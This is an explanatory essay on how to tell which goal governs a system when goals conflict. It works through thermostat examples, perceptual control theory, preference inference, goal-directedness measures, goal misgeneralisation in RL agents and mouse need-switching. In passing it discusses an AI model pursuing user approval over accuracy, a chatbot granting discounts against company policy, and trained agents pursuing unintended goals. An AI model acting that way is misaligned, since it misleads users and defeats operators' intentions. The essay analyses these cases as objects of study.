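# Attributing control and agency in systems with conflicting goals

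## What it means for a goal to govern a system

People, organisations and machines often have several goals at once, and sometimes no course of action can satisfy them all. Attributing control in such a case means saying which goal determines what the system does, while attributing agency means saying who or what performs the resulting action. Both problems come up in courtrooms and in research on artificial intelligence, but they can also arise with just two machines in a room.

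Suppose the room contains a heater set to 30 degrees Celsius and a cooler set to 20. The temperature settles at 25, and both machines keep running all day, the heater because the room is colder than 30 and the cooler because it is warmer than 20. Which of them controls the temperature?

Both the heater and the cooler affect the room's temperature, since unplugging the cooler makes the room hotter and unplugging the heater makes it colder. This counts against saying that neither machine is in control just because the room is at neither set temperature. Another serious answer is that the person who set the dials is in charge, but if two people set one dial each, the same question arises about them.

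### The vocabulary of the room

This section uses four terms, most of them from control engineering. A *system* is any set of parts whose behaviour someone wants to explain as a whole. The heater is a system, and so is the room with both machines in it. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about or maintain. This definition is deliberately thin, so that a heater can have a goal without wanting anything. A *controller* is a part that compares a sensed value with a target value, called its *set-point*, and acts to reduce the difference. The heater and the cooler each contain a controller, and both act on the same air.

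Controllers with the same set-point can differ greatly in *gain*, which is how strongly a controller acts for each unit of difference from its set-point. If the heater gives out 150 watts for every degree the room is below 30, it gives out 750 watts at 25 degrees. A heater with double the gain would give out 1,500 watts at that temperature, so the room would settle above 25.

A *disturbance* is an outside influence that would move the controlled value if nothing opposed it, such as an open window in January. The cooler is also a disturbance to the heater, because the heater's controller does not distinguish a machine that removes heat from a draught that does the same. If this heater can give out at most 1,500 watts, it reaches that limit when the room cools to 20 degrees. At or below that temperature, it is in *saturation*, the state of a controller that is already acting at its maximum,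 so its output stays the same even if the room cools to 15.

Building engineers try to avoid rooms like this one. They set the heating to come on at a lower temperature than the cooling, and call the gap between the two the deadband. The office-building study *Extending air temperature setpoints* explains that zones inside the gap need neither heating nor cooling. If the gap is closed, the machines start to work against each other, possibly without anyone in the room noticing. *Control Freak*, a trade article in ACHR News, describes a heating valve and a cooling valve that share a set-point of 72°F (22°C). The heating overshoots, so the cooling valve opens. The cooling then undershoots, and the heating valve opens again. The room stays at about 72°F, but the owner pays for the energy and the worn valves. Someone who looked only at the thermometer would think the room had a single controller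 that worked well.

### Prevailing, persisting and governing

The phrase "in charge" conflates three claims about a goal. A goal *prevails* when the outcome satisfies it, whatever the cause. It *persists* when the system keeps pursuing it even as this takes more resources or meets more opposition. It *governs* to the extent that changing it, with all else fixed, would change what the system does.

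A family outing shows how these can differ. On Sunday the parents decide, without much enthusiasm, to drive to the museum. Their small child wants to go to the beach and keeps asking after they refuse, even when they start withholding ice cream as a punishment. Their teenager would rather have stayed at home but doesn't say so. The museum is shut. The parents give up at once and turn the car round, and everyone spends the afternoon at home.

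The teenager's goal prevailed, but nobody pursued it, and the afternoon would have gone the same way if the teenager had longed to see the museum. The child's goal persisted but had no effect on the route. The car would have taken the same roads if the child had been asking for the swimming pool. The parents' goal governed the car, because the family would have gone to the zoo if the parents had wanted to. Yet that goal neither prevailed nor persisted, since the parents gave it up when they found the door locked.

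The child's wish for the beach did govern what the child said. The question "which goal governs?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the behaviour and the system.

Philosophers of biology have had particular trouble distinguishing persistence toward a goal from success in reaching it. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reviews a tradition that defines goal-directed systems by their behaviour. Such a system reaches an outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that outcome. But plenty of goal-directed behaviour fails. A machine with undamped feedback may overshoot its target every time and never recover, and an observer who infers goals from past successes cannot identify that machine's goal. Persistence therefore has to be defined by how the system responds to obstacles, whether or not it reaches its goal.

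In the room at 25 degrees, neither machine's goal prevails. Both goals persist, in that each controller works harder when something pushes the temperature further from its set-point. Both also govern to some extent, because turning either dial changes the temperature. How far each one governs depends on the conditions. Suppose the room has dropped to 18 degrees on a cold night and the heater is saturated. Turning its dial up from 30 to 35 changes nothing, because the heater is already working as hard as it can. Turning the dial down to 25 does make a difference, cutting the output from 1,500 watts to 1,050.

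### Two accounts of control

Nobody has a settled definition of control for deciding such cases. Two recent attempts to define it, both by people concerned with AI, differ in where they start.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They complain that people who warn of losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. Their definition excludes goals that are foregone conclusions, so humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. It also excludes success that comes from luck, so someone who hopes to win the lottery, and wins, was still not in control. The teenager's quiet afternoon at home is excluded because it too came about by luck.

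They distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to achieve the goal (a narrower sense of "system" than the one above), though one thing can be both. An entity in control can set goals and reset them when they fail. Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the goals of its subsystems fit well enough with the goals above them. The system also has enough capacity to counteract disturbances. A heating system that copes with ordinary weather may lack that capacity in a blizzard. A thermostat doesn't meet the first condition, because someone outside it sets its goal, so on this account neither machine in the room is in control. The remaining question is whether whoever turned the dials is in control. If one person turned both, that person set two goals that no machinery could achieve together.

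This approach makes it easy to ask whether a given person or company is in control of a given goal and, if not, what went wrong. For example, the goal may have been unattainable, the sensor faulty or the heater too small. The approach also allows for control at different levels, since a delivery company can be in control of whether its parcels arrive on time while letting its drivers decide how to drive.

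Comparing conflicting goals is harder. Chin and colleagues formalise control as a function that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no, though they add that the "yes" is never absolute. Suppose two people each set one dial and the room stays at 25, which neither wants. The function returns no for both, however much one of them adds to the other's electricity bill. The paper leaves cases where several parties react to one another for future work. When nobody has stated a goal, the framework uses past decisions to infer it, and a subsystem's poor decisions can count as evidence of a misaligned goal. But the subsystem may instead have had the right goal and chosen badly. This distinction matters for deciding which goal governs, though it may not matter to a manager who only wants the parcels delivered.

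In *Control*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), asks what determines the direction in which a mind ends up pushing the world. He defines control as whatever lies behind the answers to questions like "What's controlling X?" When someone says that a desire for ice cream is controlling where they walk, the control is whatever it is about how they choose their steps that makes this a good explanation. He also tries defining control as one element making another do something, determining its behaviour, modifying its state, or selecting something by a criterion, but he is not satisfied with any of these. "Makes" and "determines" are no clearer than "controls", and spelling them out as causation would leave out part of what people mean. Some of the definitions are also too broad, since they would count a message that leads a reader to revise a belief as controlling the reader.

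He prefers to talk of control rather than values because he does not want to assume that a mind's values are free of fundamental conflict, or that a mind must represent every direction in which it pushes the world. He also does not treat control as a fixed quantity divided among the parts of a system. For example, if two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both break it. His example of conflict is similar to the room above. A thermostat is set to 90°F (32°C) while a window air conditioner runs against it. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but the more powerful it is, the harder the furnace has to work, so it still exerts real force on the temperature. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, one could report at most that the air conditioner's owner is not getting a cool room.

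Two people can explain the same walk by different desires, and tsvibt's account offers no procedure for finding out which of them is wrong. A commenter on the essay proposed a stricter definition, in which control means holding a measurable property near a reference value despite other influences. An avalanche determines what happens to a village, but it does not control the outcome, because it would not veer towards a village it was about to miss. The commenter argued that control needs a variable, a means of sensing it, a reference value, a range of actions that influence the variable, and a rule that picks actions to bring it closer to the reference value. The reply was that this notion is fine but leaves the question open, because even if a mind consists of control systems, somebody would still have to identify them and explain where their reference values come from.

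The commenter seems right about the avalanche, and the definition of a controller given earlier takes a similar approach. But this doesn't show how far the heater's goal and the cooler's goal each govern the room, because both devices have all five ingredients. To find out, someone has to turn a dial and watch what happens.

Changing the goal while keeping everything else fixed is easy with a thermostat, because an experimenter can adjust its set-point directly. A person's ambition has no such setting, and neither does whatever disposition a language model picks up in training. Anything an experimenter does to change these goals is likely to change other things too. Most of the difficulty in attributing control to complicated systems comes from this.

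### When goals stop agreeing

If the two set-points are swapped, the heater comes on below 20 degrees and the cooler above 30. On a mild day neither runs, and the same would be true if the cooler were broken. An observer could therefore watch the room stay at 25 degrees for a week without learning whether the cooler works, and would find out only when an afternoon was hot enough to push the room above 30.

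AI systems pose the same problem with more at stake. Suppose an assistant's behaviour fits two goals, giving accurate answers and pleasing the user. When the accurate answer is also the welcome one, both goals lead to the same output, so a thousand good conversations of this kind support either goal equally well. Distinguishing the goals requires cases where the accurate answer is unwelcome. The thousand conversations do rule out an assistant that gets things wrong even when the truth would please the user, but they are weak evidence about what happens when accuracy and approval conflict.

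A conflict can also appear without anyone changing a goal. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that gives a driver a truckload to deliver. When bad weather closes the road, getting that load through in that truck no longer serves the company's goal of timely and affordable delivery, so two goals that were aligned now conflict. Their examples of AI at odds with its operator include an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. When no discount is at issue, a reply that satisfies the customer can also satisfy the airline, so routine conversations would give little warning of a conflict. Even the failure is ambiguous, because the chatbot may have had something like a goal of satisfying customers, or it may have had no goal in the matter and simply misstated the policy.

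This suggests that an investigator should first establish which goals the system has, because a conflict between goals it does not have proves nothing. A goal proposed to explain behaviour is only a *candidate goal* until someone has tested it. The investigator then arranges or finds a conflict in which the candidate goals would lead to different outcomes. The result needs interpretation, since the goal that prevails or persists may not be the one that governs. Even a goal that does govern may belong to a part whose target another part sets and keeps within bounds, as the person at the dial does with the heater, so the investigator still has to locate the controller. The investigator can then ask whose action it was. The *agent*, the system to which people attribute actions and goals, could be the person at the dial or the household that agreed to heat the room.

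## Finding out which goals a system is pursuing

One way to check a candidate goal is to block the system and see whether it finds a way around. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* retells a parable by the psychologist William James, in which iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. The filings stop against a card placed in front of the magnet, while Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet. Without the obstacles, an observer might think that both had a goal.

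### The test for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theory is a school of psychology that explains behaviour as the work of controllers inside the organism, each keeping some perception near a set-point. Its members have developed James's obstacle into a procedure, the *test for the controlled variable*. Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019), in *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, and Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe it in much the same way:

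1. Propose a variable that the system may be keeping at some value.
2. Choose a disturbance, and work out how far it would move the variable if nothing resisted.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. Compare the two. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, drop the candidate and propose another. If it moves much less, find out what is holding it back.
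5. Repeat with different disturbances.

Psychologists usually change one thing and hope to see an effect on another. Here, as Powers and colleagues point out, an effect counts against the hypothesis, which is supported if the variable stays the same.

Suppose an investigator suspects that the heater in the room described earlier is controlling the room's temperature. The cooler has been removed, and the heater's dial is covered. It is 10 degrees outdoors and 25 in the room, and the heater is giving out 750 watts. The room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than outdoors. That night the outdoor temperature drops to 2 degrees. If the heater had stayed at 750 watts, the room would have cooled by 8 degrees, to 17. Instead, it cools only to 23, and the heater's output rises to 1,050 watts.

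This is encouraging, but some heating systems have their sensor outdoors and turn up the heat in cold weather. A heater that added 37.5 watts for every degree of cooling outdoors would have produced the same readings without sensing the room at all. So on the next 10-degree day the investigator brings in a 400-watt portable heater. If the original heater responds only to the outdoor temperature, its output won't change and the room should warm by 8 degrees. Instead, the original heater cuts its output by 300 watts, and the room warms by only 2 degrees.

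Powers and colleagues give a general equation for a controller in a steady state. With its conversion constants set to 1, it becomes

$$T = \frac{G}{1+G}\,r + \frac{1}{1+G}\,D$$

where $T$ is the room's temperature, $r$ is the set-point and $D$ is the temperature the room would have without the heater. $G$ is the *loop gain*, which combines the strength of the controller's response with the effect of that response on the room. It is 3 here, because the heater adds 150 watts per degree and the room loses 50. A disturbance worth 8 degrees therefore moves the room by 8/4, or 2. With $G$ known, the investigator can also solve for the hidden set-point, which is 30. Someone who took the room's usual temperature for its set-point would have said 25.

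The test can miss a real controller. This heater can't produce more than 1,500 watts, so on a very cold night, when it is already at full power, any further cooling lowers the room's temperature by the full amount predicted without control. An investigator who ran the test only on such nights would wrongly conclude that the heater wasn't controlling the temperature.

This method also works on animals. Powers and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a beaver building a dam might guess that it is trying to reduce the noise of running water. Researchers tested this by playing the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. Powers and colleagues conclude that beavers control the sound and keep it as close to silence as they can. The experiment shows that beavers will act on the sound when no water is escaping. But a beaver might want to stop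 leaks and use the noise to find them, and a silent leak would be a better test of that.

According to Carey and colleagues, researchers have mostly used the test in computer tasks where a person keeps a cursor on a target. They propose an interview version, in which a question acts as the disturbance and the interviewer sees whether the person pushes back. This version seems much weaker because nobody can calculate how far an answer would have moved if the person had not resisted, and people also push back against questions that are merely rude.

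### Why watching is not enough

Observers can be very bad at identifying a system's goal when they can't apply a disturbance of their own. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one end of a pair of rubber bands joined by a knot. The demonstrator, on the right, moved his pen about. The volunteer, on the left, had been told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, which meant moving the other pen by about the same amount in the opposite direction. The pens left trails on the board, and viewers had to say what the volunteer had been told to do.

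In the first study, at university open days, none of the roughly 100 viewers worked out what the volunteer was doing. In the second, an online survey that mentioned the knot in its instructions, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Many viewers thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the task was to copy the demonstrator or do the opposite. When the researchers told the online viewers the answer, 139 of the 203 rated it highly believable.

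In a third study, Willett and colleagues tested whether people had been looking at the wrong thing by asking 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the knot-watchers and four of the pen-watchers answered correctly. The knot-watchers reported spending more time on the knot, but said they had still watched the pen for much of the video.

A good controller's actions are a misleading guide to its goal because they follow the disturbance. Powers and colleagues have a computer demonstration in which a ball drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, each under a separate disturbance. The player picks one of these features and holds it steady with the mouse, which affects all three equally. To hold the position steady, for example, the player has to cancel the sideways drift. The same mouse movements also change the shape and the tilt, but don't cancel the disturbances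 to them. So the mouse movements correlate best with the two features that the player is *not* controlling.

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot over the dot. After they fitted six parameters, its pen movements accounted for 97% of the variance in the volunteer's. They take this as strong support for the knot being the controlled variable, with the mirroring as a side effect. But a model that only mirrored the demonstrator's pen would have drawn almost the same picture, because mirroring keeps the knot still. The reason to believe the volunteer was controlling the knot is that someone had told them to. An experimenter who didn't know this could have tested it by tugging on the knot. A volunteer controlling the knot would have pulled it back, whereas one mirroring the other pen would have had no reason to.

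### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

Even if an observer could run every such test, and so knew what a system would do in any situation, that knowledge would not be enough to determine the system's goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a general model of decision-making.

Their model of a person has two hidden parts. A *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A *planner* $p$, which includes all the person's skills and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. The person's *policy* $\pi$ is what they do in each situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The observer sees $\pi$ and has to work out $R$.

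For any policy and any reward function whatever, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy regardless of the reward function it receives. Take Ann, who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
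| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | -1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

More observation does not help identify Ann's goal. If she learns that someone has swapped the labels on the tea and coffee jars, she will reach for the jar marked "coffee" whether she is a rational tea-lover or an anti-rational tea-hater. In general, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged.

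When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Negating both adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The pair with the indifferent planner is even simpler, because any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and this one needs little else. These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design an odd language in which the program for the correct pair is very short.

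Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. A preference for simplicity can't distinguish the tea-lover from the anti-rational tea-hater in any case, and if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it also favors false explanations over the true one.

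Armstrong and Mindermann reply by adding assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are being, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One obvious assumption is that people are at least moderately good at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational Ann. It is less useful for a student who hands in every essay late, because he may not care about the essays, or he may care a great deal and be bad at planning his time. A program built on the assumption that people choose well apart from random slips would count his lateness as a preference.

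The earlier definition of a goal, as something a system acts to bring about, relies on a similar assumption. It lets us ignore the possibility that a heater's goal is to cool the room and that it heats the room by mistake. This is harmless for heaters, but for the student it risks counting a failure as a goal.

Interventions help only if they change something inside the system. Disturbing Ann's kitchen reveals more of her policy, but the theorem holds even if the observer knows her whole policy. Turning a heater's dial is more informative, because an indifferent planner would behave the same way at every setting. Researchers can attempt something similar with a neural network by finding and changing its internal representations. But turning the dial still does not rule out a reversed planner with a reversed target, which would respond in the same way.

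That explanation is implausible because we know how heaters are made. An engineer who wants warm rooms has no reason to build a machine that aims at cold and then reverses all its decisions. The same reasoning applies to a machine that people trained rather than designed, if they know what the training rewarded.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

A candidate goal can also fit behaviour more or less well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict what the system does. The paper defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

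The goal takes the form of a *utility function* $U$, which scores outcomes. For every average score that the system could achieve, the method finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This gives a set of model policies, $\Pi_U$, which covers every level of competence. MEG uses whichever of them best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

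The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over what the system actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs left or right. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or about -0.50. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5$, or about -0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for getting cheese. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran left would score 0, even though its movements are perfectly predictable,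 because they don't depend on where the cheese is.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The model policies include ones that do worse than chance, so a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues say that this fits the idea of measuring whether a system's performance is an accident, and that anyone who dislikes it can give the scores of worse-than-random policies a negative sign. Without that sign, a high score does not show whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or avoiding it.

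The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the investigator leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but hard in most other settings.

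One experiment shows how the best-fitting goal can differ from the one a system was built to pursue. A simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal region, which the researchers widen from one square to four. As the region grows, the agent's score for reaching it falls, because more policies would get there anyway. But the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its score for the narrower goal of reaching those squares stays high. An observer looking for the best explanation would therefore attribute the narrower goal to the agent.

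### Goals that coincide in training

If the mouse's cheese always sat beside a lamp, the mouse would have the same MEG for reaching the lamp as for reaching the cheese. Two goals coincided in a similar way in a video game experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

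They called this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remained good at getting through levels, but it used this skill for something other than what its designers intended. Nobody could have discovered this from the training levels, where reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same moves. The levels with the moved coin showed that the coin was not governing the agent's route, but they left open whether the end of the level was, since an agent with a habit of running right would have done much the same. Distinguishing these two explanations would require a level that ended on the left.

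Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere may not fix the training. Suppose one training level in 10,000 has its coin away from the end. An agent that always heads for the end then misses at most one reward in 10,000, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable to this problem when the situations that distinguish the goals are rare enough. It also proves that training for minimax regret is robust to it. *Regret* is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got, and minimax training tries to make the largest such gap as small as possible. The rare level then matters as much as any other, provided training can find it.

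Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue when several would have earned the same reward. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent looking for anything red would have done as well as one looking for any cross. They then put two objects in each maze, including combinations the agent had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 runs. The main analysis covered 276 pairs of objects and 108 agents, most of which had trained on one object and then another.

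The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, as other researchers have found for this type of neural network. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

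Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that simulates how training changes the value of each colour and shape. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to a fixed total, say 10. An agent trained on red crosses ends up with 5 for red and 5 for crosses. If it then trains on black crosses, crosses already have a value of 5, so they rise to 7.5 and black rises to only 2.5, while red stays at 5. This agent should prefer a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent training was on black crosses.

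The full model uses 57 shared parameters to predict the preferences of 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. All the agents had the same kind of network and were in the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young ran each training history only once. Knowing how an agent was trained could replace some tests of that agent, but only because Brown and Young had already tested many similar agents in mazes where the candidate goals led to different objects.

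## What happens when two goals pull on the same outcome

The dials on the heater and the cooler show each machine's goal, but not how much each goal contributes to the temperature when both machines are running. For simple controllers, these contributions can be calculated exactly.

### A temperature that nobody chose

Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, describes the action of a single controller with a linear equation. Two controllers acting on the same variable $p$ need two such equations:

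$$o_1 = G_1(r_1 - p), \qquad o_2 = G_2(r_2 - p)$$

The set-points are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the gains are $G_1$ and $G_2$. Each output $o$ is measured by how far it moves $p$, so a heater with an output of 4 is making the room 4 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. If $d$ is the value $p$ would have with no control at all, then once the room has settled

$$p = d + o_1 + o_2$$

Substituting the outputs into this equation and solving for $p$ gives

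$$p = \frac{d + G_1 r_1 + G_2 r_2}{1 + G_1 + G_2}$$

This is a weighted average of the two set-points and the uncontrolled value. Each set-point is weighted by its controller's gain, and the uncontrolled value has a weight of 1. Raising $r_1$ by one degree, with all else fixed, raises $p$ by $G_1/(1+G_1+G_2)$. That fraction is the set-point's *influence*, which measures how much the outcome depends on that goal.

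Suppose the room would be at 25 degrees with both machines off. The heater is set to 30 with a gain of 6, and the cooler is set to 20 with a gain of 3. The temperature is then (25 + 180 + 60)/10, or 26.5 degrees. The heater's set-point has an influence of 0.6 and the cooler's has 0.3.

Without the cooler, the heater would need an output of only 4.3 to keep the room at 29.3 degrees. With the cooler running, the heater's output is 21, and the cooler removes 19.5 of that. In a room that loses 50 watts per degree, this means 1,050 watts of heating and 975 watts of cooling, for a net 75 watts of heating.

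| Machines running | Temperature | Heater's output | Cooler's output | Influence of heater's set-point | Influence of cooler's set-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater alone | 29.3 | 4.3 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Cooler alone | 21.25 | – | -3.75 | – | 0.75 |
| Both | 26.5 | 21 | -19.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both, heater limited to 10 | 23.75 | 10 | -11.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both, with ten times the gain | 26.6 | 201 | -199 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

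Turning the heater's dial up by one degree adds 2.4 to the heater's output, and the cooler removes 1.8 of that. So the heater's goal affects the cooler's electricity bill as well as the temperature.

If the heater's output can't exceed 10, the heater saturates and the temperature falls to 23.75 degrees. The heater's set-point then has no influence, as on the cold night described earlier, while the influence of the cooler's set-point rises to 0.75. Someone who judged control by which machine was running at full output would wrongly pick the heater. Unplugging the heater would still cool the room to 21.25 degrees, but changing its set-point has no effect unless someone turns it below about 25.4.

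Better controllers make the conflict worse. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, argued this in a 1973 book quoted in the blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013). His example is two people who reach opposite sides of a swinging door at the same moment. When one pushes, the other sees the door moving the wrong way and pushes back. In the room example, multiplying both gains by ten changes the temperature by only about 0.15 degrees but raises the heater's output from 21 to 201. A real machine would probably reach its maximum output long before that, so the result of a conflict between two good controllers may depend mainly on which reaches its limit first.

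Powers thought that conflict could disable parts of the brain as effectively as cutting them out. Judging by the equations, this happens to a controller only once it is saturated. While neither machine is saturated, the pair resists disturbances better than either would alone. A change in the weather that would cool an uncontrolled room by 8 degrees cools this room by only 0.8. An investigator who ran the test for the controlled variable would find what looked like one controller with a gain of 9 and a set-point of 26.7 degrees, although neither machine was set to that temperature.

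Neither machine could detect the conflict on its own; that would take something that observes both. *Part 3. Interactions and Reorganization*, a web page on how control units affect one another, points out that no signal inside a control unit shows how much it is disturbing another.

### Conflict, hierarchy, niches and cooperation

Control theory usually deals with one controller acting on one thing. In *Elements of a cybernetic epistemology*, Nechansky (2007) considered two controllers acting on the same thing and concluded that they can interact only through conflict, hierarchy or cooperation. These three, plus the usual case of a controller with a domain to itself, which he calls a niche, are his four *modes of coexistence*.

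*The four modes of coexistence in psychology and group dynamics* (Nechansky, 2016) gives criteria for recognising each mode. In a conflict, both parties try to enforce their own targets. In a hierarchy, at least one party submits to the other's target. Parties in separate niches pursue their own targets and interact as little as possible. Cooperating parties negotiate a shared target. Two people who set the dials to 30 and 20 are in conflict. They could form a hierarchy by letting one of them set both dials, or separate niches by putting up an insulated partition and each keeping half the room. They could also cooperate by agreeing on 25, with the heater coming on at 24 and the cooler at 26.

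How two parties end up interacting depends on how each approaches the situation. In *The interaction matrix* (Nechansky, 2016), each party starts by doing one of four things: setting targets for the other, having no targets of its own, setting targets only for its own niche, or looking for shared targets. This gives sixteen combinations. For example, when one party sets targets for the other, the result is a hierarchy if the other has no targets and a conflict if it does.

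Nechansky presents this as a complete list of the options for goal-directed systems, but it fits people better than machines. The heater and cooler conflict because both act on the same air, not because the heater sets a target for the cooler. The modes also don't specify how much each goal determines the outcome. Limiting the heater's power shifts all the influence to the cooler's set-point, yet the mode remains conflict.

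Goals can start to conflict without changing, as the delivery company's did when the road closed. Similarly, if someone switches both machines on when the room is at 35 degrees, only the cooler runs until the temperature drops below 30, when the heater comes on and works against it.

It is also hard to keep control units from affecting each other's variables. A heater and a humidifier control different things, but warming the air lowers its relative humidity, so the heater may keep the humidifier running. According to *Part 3. Interactions and Reorganization*, units can avoid disturbing each other by acting only in ways that don't affect each other's variables, but this makes them less efficient. In a large enough set of units, some pair will almost certainly interfere with each other.

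### Ways of settling a conflict

An animal can't separate its goals from one another, because they all depend on the same body. It needs some way to decide what that body does next.

One option is a compromise, such as the room's 26.5 degrees, which works when a result in between is useful. Two people who want dinner at six and at eight can eat at seven, but someone halfway between a bowl of food and a bowl of water can't eat or drink. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem back to Aristotle, who asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck in the middle. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass.

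Sometimes a single action can serve two goals. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, gives the example of studying in a group, which is sociable but may be less effective than studying alone. His review of research on human self-regulation suggests that such solutions may be rare, so people usually have to pick one goal and suppress the others.

Under a *fixed priority*, the same goal always comes first. An overloaded lift stays where it is, no matter how many passengers press the buttons. Under *winner takes all*, the strongest goal at the moment determines the behaviour. Muraven lists several things that can strengthen a person's goal, including the value of the outcome, the chance of success, habit and cues in the surroundings.

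The remaining option is *alternation*, in which the goals take turns. This can result from winner takes all if acting on a goal weakens it. A hungry and thirsty animal might eat until its thirst was stronger than its hunger, then drink until its hunger was stronger again. Muraven says people also switch goals when they have satisfied one, when they are making too little progress, or when something reminds them of another. He thinks suppressing the other goals gets harder over time, which makes people more likely to switch even when they are making good progress on the current one.

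Someone who watches an animal eat for ten minutes can't tell which rule it is following. It may always put food before water, it may be responding to whichever need is stronger, or it may be taking turns between eating and drinking.

### Taking turns

Richman and colleagues deprived mice of both food and water, then let them choose repeatedly between water and salted liquid food. Each mouse's head was held still in front of two spouts, one for each option. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked first. On the rest, a different odour signalled that neither was available. A session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough. The main results come from 15 mice and 22 sessions.

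The mice chose food for a while, suddenly switched to water, and later switched back. The lengths of these bouts fit a process in which each choice has about a 6% chance of being a switch, regardless of how long the bout has lasted. This behavior differs from what three other strategies would produce. If the mice gave one need fixed priority, they would satisfy it completely before turning to the other. If they always served the greater need, they would work on that one until the two were equal, then alternate at regular intervals. If they chose at random, they would show no pattern.

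The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its previous choice was a better predictor of its next one. When the two needs were roughly equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and this figure generally stayed above 80% even as their need for the other option grew. So a mouse can keep choosing food without being hungrier than it is thirsty.

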